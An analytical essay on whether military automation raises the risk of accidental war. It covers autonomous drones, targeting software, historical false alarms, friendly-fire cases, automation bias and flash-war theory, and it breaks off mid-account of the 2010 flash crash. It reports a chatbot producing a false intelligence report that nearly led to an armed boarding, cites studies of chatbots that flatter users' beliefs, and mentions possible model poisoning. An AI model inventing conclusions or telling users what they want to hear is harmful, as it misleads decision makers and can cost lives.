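# Does Military Automation Raise the Risk of Accidental War?

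## What accidental war means and how far militaries have automated

An accidental war is one that no government had decided to fight before the events that set it off. It can start with a navigation error, a false alarm or a clash between patrols, then escalate as each side responds to the other. During the Cold War, officials feared that a faulty radar warning or an unauthorised launch could begin a nuclear exchange. That fear has returned because armed forces now leave more of the watching, identifying, steering and firing to machines. Analysts disagree about whether this makes accidental war more or less likely.

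### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation means that a conflict intensifies or spreads. The Cold War theorists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke tied it to limits that both sides recognise without having to state them, such as respecting a border or sparing cities. According to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, Smoke held that a side escalates when it breaks one of these limits, however small the act.

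In their 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear risk, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, follow the usual practice of sorting escalation by what the actor intended. In deliberate escalation, a government intends the conflict to grow. President Donald Trump's order to begin large-scale strikes on Iran in February 2026 is a clear example.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee that the act will cross a threshold for the other side. In June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Global Hawk, an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. Outside analysts cited in The Forge think Iranian leaders expected the loss of an uncrewed aircraft to change little. Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and turned instead to cyberattacks on Iranian radars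 and missile batteries.

Accidental escalation begins with a mistaken or unauthorised act. On the night of 24 August 1940 German bombers that had lost their way dropped bombs on central London, which Hitler had so far put off limits. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and within two weeks the Luftwaffe had turned its main effort against London. (How much the Berlin raid weighed in that decision is still open to argument.)

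"Accidental war", in the broad sense used here, covers both the accidental and the inadvertent route. Historians dispute whether any war has been accidental in a stricter sense. Geoffrey Blainey flatly denied it in *The Causes of War* (1973), arguing that a shot may be fired by mistake but a government still has to decide to fight over it. The First World War is the usual test case. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders had accepted the risk of a general war and partly wanted it, whereas Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), described statesmen in several capitals stumbling towards a catastrophe they did not see.

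This disagreement is partly about what "accidental" means. Probably no war has been accidental in the sense that nobody chose anything, but several are candidates if the word means that nobody had chosen war before the triggering events. The looser definition is the useful one for studying automation, because a machine can cause the triggering event even if people then make the decision to go to war.

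### Who makes the last decision

"Automation" covers machines that differ considerably in how much people control them. Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle and fires its weapon from somewhere else. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes how operators used three aerial and two ground vehicles, each carrying a heavy machine gun, to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya. No Ukrainian soldier was nearby, but human operators controlled every machine. The common term "uncrewed system" means only that nobody is aboard, so it covers both remotely steered and self-steering machines.

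An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only a few seconds to react, so navies and air defence units have weapons with an automatic mode. Once someone switches it on, the weapon fires at anything that meets preset conditions of speed and heading. The US Navy has carried one of these weapons, the radar-guided Phalanx gun, since 1980. Its larger Aegis system and the army's Patriot missile batteries also have automatic modes. The people supervising such a weapon are "on the loop", meaning that they watch it and can stop it, while a person "in the loop" has to approve each attack.

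An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Read strictly, this definition also covers a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. In practice, the important difference is scope. The Phalanx guards a single ship against a narrow class of objects, while the weapons now in dispute travel to an area and search it. Writers also define autonomy differently. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) defines it as the ability to select and engage targets with minimal human input. The Forge, following the scholar Heather Roff, reserves "autonomous" for systems that can learn and adapt, and calls ordinary drones "automated". Claims about whether an army has used autonomous weapons often depend on which definition the speaker has in mind.

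Decision-support systems are programs that analyse data or recommend actions but do not fire weapons. Some now include a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can answer questions and write reports. A person still makes the decision, but the software strongly influences what that person sees beforehand.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Automatic defences are decades old and routine. The newer developments are in Ukraine, the war with Iran, and what the American and Chinese militaries plan to build.

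In Ukraine, operators have mostly picked the target themselves, with software locking on and steering only the last stretch of the attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a more automated attack. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators say its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and choose its own final target on the approach, probably propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise. It failed to get round a building and blew up nearby.

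The evidence for autonomy is circumstantial but fairly strong. The drone had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the drones, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and code listing the kinds of object the drone was meant to attack. But all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones in the series.

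Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Her claim covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece written on the eve of treaty talks in Geneva, recounts an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets.

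According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine has been running its own tests in Crimea. So machines have selected and killed people on both sides, but as experiments in a war that was already at full scale. These tests are evidence that the weapon exists, but we can learn very little from them about how a government would react to one in peacetime.

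Automation has gone much further in decision support. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Maven Smart System was central to the operation. This Palantir program combines intelligence from many sources and proposes and ranks targets. Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, served as an added reasoning layer inside it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September.

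These figures come from officials who are proud of the programme, and they do not separate the targets Maven proposed from those analysts would have found anyway. But the tempo is hard to doubt. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is an average of about one every four minutes, and on the first day it was one every minute and a half. Many teams worked in parallel, so these intervals are not the time anyone had to check a target. However, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who described the time for review as "exceedingly small" and thought that real human control was becoming harder to ensure. The United States chose this war, so it does not show whether software can start one, but it does show the speed commanders will have got used to when the next crisis comes.

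The US government also wants many more machines. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters led by a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable that the project's two leaders issued on 30 November. They aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Congress must pass a law to create a command of this rank, but the two leaders wrote that if it does not, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set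 up its own component command.

The mission described in the memo is mostly to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly, each costing less than what it destroys. It does not determine how many of these systems will choose their own targets.

Chinese planners speak of "intelligentised" warfare, meaning forces that use AI throughout their sensors, command posts and weapons. Sacks, an American Marine reservist writing in 2023, found China's position on autonomous weapons ambiguous. In 2016 it called for a binding UN protocol against them, but in 2017 it published the national AI plan on which its development of them rests. He was more troubled that Chinese military writers assume they can control how far a conflict escalates, and he found little work by them on how Americans would interpret the arrival of AI in China's forces. He judged both China and the United States hesitant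 to field fully autonomous lethal weapons, but his account predates the killings in Ukraine and is better on intentions than on equipment.

Governments have been most willing to promise restraint in automating nuclear launch. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI's researchers therefore look mainly at automation in conventional forces that share satellites, command networks or missiles with nuclear forces.

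### From an encounter to a war

There are too few agreed cases of accidental war to estimate a yearly rate from the historical record. A more practical approach is to divide the path to war into steps and ask how automation affects each one.

For an accidental war to start, rival forces must first come close enough for one to affect the other. During that encounter, an incident must occur, such as a collision, a mistaken shot or a drone crossing a border, and the other side must read it as deliberate. Everyone who might halt the exchange, from a local officer to a foreign mediator, must then fail to do so.

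Most real chains break before they reach war. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge attributes the error to the ship's Aegis system, while the later investigations that O'Connor mentions blamed an overwhelmed crew. Iran's leaders believed the attack was deliberate, which completed three of the four links, but no war between Iran and the United States followed. Within weeks Iran had accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

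A longer exchange began in February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel destroyed the drone and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel then struck air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange stopped only after Russia stepped in.

Written as arithmetic, the chain is a product:

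Expected accidental wars per year = encounters × incident rate × chance of a hostile reading × chance that nobody stops it

Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it, so the chance of a hostile reading means the chance given that an incident has happened. Take some invented numbers. Two rivals have 10,000 encounters a year, and one in 10,000 produces an incident, which makes one incident a year. One incident in ten looks deliberate to the other side, and in one of twenty such cases nobody manages to stop what follows:

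10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

That is one war in 200 years. Now suppose that both sides replace crewed patrols with cheap uncrewed ones. Encounters rise tenfold, but the share that lead to an incident falls to a fifth of what it was. The expected number of wars per year is then 100,000 × 0.00002 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one war in a century. The risk doubles because the rise in encounters outweighs the fall in the incident rate. If the rivals also learn to treat a stray drone as a probable malfunction, and the chance of a hostile reading halves to 0.05, the total drops back to 0.005.

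More generally, if automation multiplies the four factors by *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, it multiplies the risk by *abcd*, so it raises the risk if *abcd* is greater than 1. Even a solid finding about one factor is therefore not enough to show whether automation raises the risk overall.

A single change can affect more than one link in the formula, since software that prevents a collision may also shorten the time in which someone could call off a response. Averages can also mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the original 10,000 encounters fall in a crisis, when the chance of a hostile reading is 0.5 and the chance that nobody stops the response is 0.4. Those 100 add 0.002 wars a year, and the rest add about 0.005. One per cent of the encounters then accounts for more than a quarter of the risk, so a long record of quiet patrols without incident is weak evidence about safety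 in a crisis.

### Two opposing views

Those who expect automation to raise the risk think it does so in several ways at once. The essay in The Forge describes three: leaders take chances with machines that they would not take with crews; a rival cannot easily tell a malfunction from an attack; and automated command systems speed up events, leaving little time to reconsider. SIPRI's researchers add that a recommendation from software whose reasoning nobody can inspect may make a commander more likely to act. The extreme case is a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to each other before people can step in.

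Those who expect automation to lower the risk argue first that losing a machine leaves no dead to avenge. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less aggressively for a downed drone than for a downed crewed aircraft. Machines also do not tire or panic, and better sensors may show a commander that a feared attack is not an attack. Sacks shares many of the worries about automation, but he considers four versions of a naval blockade and judges the most stable to be one that uses autonomous weapons, provided they behave predictably and the other side understands what line triggers them.

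## How automated systems make mistakes and why people accept them

Sacks's blockade stays stable only if the weapons behave predictably, which is hard to ensure. Automated systems fail in ways their builders often do not foresee, and the people working with them sometimes believe a wrong output or misread a right one. Either mistake can cause an incident, and the kind of mistake affects whether the other side takes the incident for an attack.

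### Where the errors come from

Software that learns from examples works best in situations like those examples. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a trial of a camera system meant to detect people. Engineers trained it by having marines walk around in front of it for several days, then challenged eight marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, because it had only learned what walking people look like.

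Armed forces seldom publish failures of this kind, but American companies have to report crashes of self-driving cars. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorted the crashes reported in California in 2023. In half of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the self-driving car, which had typically braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist. Unexpected behaviour by other road users led to a third of the crashes, objects that the sensors missed caused 10 per cent, and bad planning caused 7 per cent. Developers had anticipated only the missed objects and the bad planning, so about five crashes in six came from problems that they discovered on the road. The figure for imaginary obstacles is probably too high, since Cummings infers them from rear-end collisions, which also make up about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes.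 An armed patrol boat that detected an imaginary obstacle might fire at it, whereas a car only brakes.

A system can also work exactly as intended, but with bad data. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) attributes the American strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, to data that was probably out of date.

An enemy can cause errors deliberately, with decoys, faked radio signals or forged documents. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining commanders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering,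 raises the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misleads its users. Error rates measured in peacetime are a poor guide to the risk from deception, because the enemy chooses when the error happens and will presumably choose the worst moment. A third party could use the same methods to set two rivals against each other.

Some accidents cannot be traced to a single faulty part. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two features together make accidents inevitable. The first is interactive complexity, in which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. The second is tight coupling, in which one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Perrow called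 such accidents "normal" because they result from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He also thought that extra safeguards could backfire, since each one adds a part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have good safety records, and credited constant training, backup systems and routine reporting of mistakes. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the Berkeley theory to do better, but he found a long run of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's more closely. None of them led to an accidental nuclear explosion or launch, though, and Perrow's theory gives no way to calculate how often to expect such an accident.

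In an automated fleet, one flaw can exist in every machine, a problem that human crews have to a lesser degree. Cummings reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had to recall all its vehicles because they kept driving around stopped school buses. Human drivers do this too, but for different reasons and at different times. Vehicles running the same software will make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions.

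Many safety calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error does not make another more likely, but a flaw shared by many machines breaks this assumption. Suppose that a navy has 1,000 patrol drones, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of mistaking a passing ship for an attacker. If the errors are independent, about one drone errs per day, and the chance that even 20 err on the same day is negligible. Now suppose that every error comes from one software flaw, triggered by a rare condition such as an unfamiliar radar signal across the whole area. If that condition occurs on average one day in 1,000, all 1,000 drones err on that day and none err on the others. The average is one error a day in both cases. But a rival can dismiss one stray drone as a malfunction, while a thousand drones turning hostile within the same hour look like a deliberate attack.

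### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a simulated attack from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber force. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes officers had checked the satellite and radar data and found no sign of an attack.

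A faulty computer chip caused another false warning on 3 June 1980. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent out test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, which was worth less than a dollar, began turning some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. But the numbers kept changing and differed from one headquarters to another, and once again the sensors had detected no missiles. Three days later the chip caused a further false warning.

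In both cases, material meant for training or testing caused a false warning of attack, the kind of interaction Perrow described. The people involved responded well, checking a second source of evidence before anyone recommended a launch. They also had practice, since a Senate inquiry by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had conferred over whether a signal might be a real threat.

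Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite system, Oko, reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that the country was on alert for retaliation, having shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that the report was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed anything (though it was too early for them to do so). The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

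Petrov later said he had been no more than 50 percent sure of his judgment. People who credit him with saving the world assume that his superiors would have launched on his word, but they might well have waited for radar confirmation. Still, his case shows a person using knowledge the machine lacked about what a real attack would look like.

He was probably also right to be sceptical on statistical grounds. Consider a warning system that catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Assume that a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over a million days, or some 2,700 years, the system will almost certainly catch the one attack, but it will also give about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

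(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent. The system is excellent, and yet about 999 in every 1,000 of its alarms are false, because real attacks are so rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

A second system with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Both systems will then give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, which is as often as a real attack occurs, so a double alarm is right about half the time. If the second system shares a flaw with the first and repeats half of its false alarms, a double alarm is right only 0.2 per cent of the time. In 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars were a useful check because the fault was in the computers and lines that fed the screens, not in the sensors.

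The probability that an alarm is right also depends on how likely an attack is that day. In a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same system is right half the time. Officers therefore have good reason to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But nobody knows the true chance of an attack on a given day, and frightened people may greatly overestimate it.

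### Patriot crews and the *Vincennes*

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March, they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, an early account in Government Executive (2003), gives the date as 24 March. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, a battery targeted an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the Patriot's radar.

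The Patriot battery was not receiving the Tornado's identification signal. Its software classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the soldiers thought they were the target. They had about 60 seconds to decide and accepted the classification, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). A broken beacon could explain one such mistake, but the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* pointed out that three separate cases made chance faults of that kind unlikely.

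A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found several causes for the Patriot batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft. The system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. The batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have told them to hold fire. The batteries also ran largely automatically, and their operators were "trained to trust the system's software" (quoted in MIT Technology Review). The task force thought this arrangement suited defence against a heavy missile barrage, but it counted only nine ballistic missile attacks by Iraq, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. If the Patriots' targets are taken to be the nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft, nearly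 one in five was friendly.

According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked with air defence crews for over 35 years, is more cautious about that remedy in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argues that people who mostly watch a machine become poor at stepping in, and that routine drills do not prepare them for the rare occasions when they must. A crew with more authority but the same training might have made the same decision.

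In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft, despite having accurate data. The Aegis system's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them and gathering speed, and they associated it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew had been warned about possible air attack. The US Navy's investigators thought that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby American frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged it harmless.

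The Aegis displays on the *Vincennes* made the mistake easier because they showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to remember earlier readings and compare them under fire. But the crew acted on a threat that the system had not reported, rather than trusting a false report from it. Software that flagged the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code might have saved the airliner. The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases therefore point to opposite remedies, and simply giving people more control, or less, is unlikely to solve both problems.

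In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* reports that investigators found poor tracking, identification failures, misaligned data networks and a tired crew, but still judged that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group gave the first clear warning from outside the ship after noticing friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile.

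### The Chinese ship

None of these cases involved a modern AI system. The best-known case that does involve one happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN revealed it that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and other outlets then retold CNN's account.

The error began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, which Bradley leads. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst entered this material into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepted communications and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

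The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it within the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product. Readers would normally assume from the format that a trained person had weighed the sources, but software had supplied both the conclusion and the format.

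The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake, and called off the operation.

The whole account comes from four anonymous people, and only two of them described the preparations to board. One called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A defence official told Ornedo (2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

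CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the ship's destination is unknown. As Keating points out, the report does not explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error. How they found it matters most for judging the danger, because the system worked, though late, if a routine review caught the mistake, but it was luck if somebody happened to have doubts.

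"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and an earlier case is evidence against it. In 1993 American intelligence made much the same mistake without any AI, and the United States accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting.

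Even so, the 2026 case was more dangerous than the *Yinhe* affair in some respects, because the boarding party was armed and the United States was already at war in the region. A government whose drone malfunctions and strays across a border can truthfully say that nobody ordered it, but American commanders would have ordered this boarding, so China would have been correct to read it as deliberate. An intelligence error can thus lead to an intentional act before the other side sees anything, and that act is much harder to excuse than a malfunction.

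Chinese reactions were mild, at least in public, perhaps partly because the boarding did not take place. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes analysts in the state-run Global Times who called for joint work on AI safety.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false output, or to miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid caught 97 per cent of the events they were supposed to notice. Students with a usually reliable aid caught only 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed.

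Chatbots have a similar effect on reasoning. Defense One describes research at the Wharton business school on what Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call "cognitive surrender". In experiments published in January 2026, they gave people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and let them consult a chatbot secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. These people were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even after errors. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

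A Princeton paper from February, which Defense One also cites, studied chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Participants had to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who worked with an ordinary chatbot grew more confident in their guesses but came no closer to finding the rule, because the chatbot mostly gave them examples that fitted what they already believed. If an analyst already suspects a ship, a similar tool could make the suspicion seem confirmed.

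These were civilians solving puzzles, with no colleagues to check their work and no lives at stake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, came closer to the military problem by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. These results are fairly encouraging about training, but less so about a military that is handing out new tools faster than it can teach people to use them.

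Field evidence is thinner. Keating cites a report in +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas members that was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. He also calls the Chinese ship a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but the public facts do not rule out plain carelessness. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former air force intelligence officer, told him that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see what lies behind it.

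### What testing can catch

Testing is good at finding frequent errors in conditions that the testers thought to include. Finding rare errors takes far more trials. As a rule of thumb, to be 95 per cent sure that a fault occurs less than once in *n* trials, one needs about 3*n* trials without a failure. To show that a drone misidentifies fewer than one ship in a million, a navy would need about three million encounters without an error, in conditions resembling those the drone will meet in a crisis. The navy may have to repeat the tests after a software update.

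Simulation can provide a large number of tests, but it contains only what its designers put into it. Cummings argues that developers of self-driving cars would never have found their most common types of crash in simulation, and she wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI. She adds that the United States has instead cut its AI testing staff. Even a physical range could not test a system against tactics an enemy invents later.

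Testing the machine on its own is not enough either. A good score for the chatbot would not have shown that an analyst would paste its answer into an official report, or that readers would send aircraft because of it. To learn that, testers would have to give false answers to real staff and see who passes them on or acts on them. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not know how the military was using its tools. Ornedo reports that different parts of the American government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output.

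Testing can reveal a fault without leading to a fix. The Patriot's trouble in telling friend from foe was well known before the invasion of Iraq. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and said it remained puzzled about why it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

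## How machine speed can outrun human control

A military cannot test how its automated systems will react to a rival's, because neither side will share its software with the other. Two systems that each work as intended alone may still escalate to a fight when they interact, and if that takes only seconds, nobody will have time to stop it.

### The flash-war argument

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that machines already control the fighting in one narrow area, automatic air defence. He expects this area to grow over several decades, until coordinated swarms of thousands of drones are fighting along a whole front. Commanders could then change the swarms' general instructions but could not step in during the fighting. Scharre fears that the result could be a flash war.

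*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how an accidental war might begin. In a severe crisis, two rivals have moved swarms close to each other. Either swarm could destroy the other within a few seconds, which is the missiles' flight time according to Duck of Minerva's *Speed Kills*, so a swarm that waits for a human decision may be destroyed before the decision comes. Each side therefore programs its swarm to dodge or fire back at the first sign of attack. Then one swarm mistakes sunlight for a rocket flame, misreads a sudden turn by the other swarm, or malfunctions, and it fires.

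Once a system fires the first shot of a flash war by mistake, the other side really is under attack, and both sides' systems can escalate from there without any further error. Rechecking the data could expose a false warning like the one Petrov faced, but after that first shot it would only confirm that the enemy is firing.

Better engineering may not remove the problem. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) argues that an enemy can exploit a weapon whose behaviour it can predict perfectly, so designers will always leave in some unpredictability. He adds that experience will be of limited help, because each side keeps replacing its software, and how two old systems behaved may not predict how their successors will. A government might not even know under what conditions its own weapons would fire first, which is a further difficulty for Sacks's blockade.

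Few commanders would choose weapons that might start a war on their own, but competition could push them to do so. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions, but faster. According to Altmann and Sauer, Work said in 2016 that his country would hand over lethal authority only for tasks that outpace human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare, but conceded that this might change if it faced a less cautious competitor.

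Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied automation bias with Lauren Kahn, doubts that militaries will give up control so readily. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he points out that militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly and like to keep full control over them. He is writing mainly about nuclear forces, though, and his point applies less well to a ship that a missile will hit in ten seconds. The pressure to automate is probably strongest where a slow response is useless, and weaker for decisions to attack.

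In earlier work, described in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz analyses autonomous weapons by two characteristics, greater speed and less human control. A weapon can have one without the other. The Phalanx gun reacts very quickly but only to objects heading for its ship, while the Molniya drone that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently chose its own target but took minutes to get there. A flash war requires both sides to have weapons that are fast and free to attack the enemy's forces. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism would not work if only one side had such weapons.

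An automatic system's choice of targets therefore matters. Firing at the launcher gives the enemy a new attack to respond to, whereas destroying only the incoming missiles does not. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire, so a system's settings can determine whether it only defends or also counter-attacks.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

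Nobody has seen a flash war, so writers on the subject often use the example of the American stock market, where computers already react to each other too quickly for people to follow. At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

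High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed these sales for nine minutes. Then they began to sell too, which raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Regulators later found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program counted all this as volume and kept selling. The price of the contract fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

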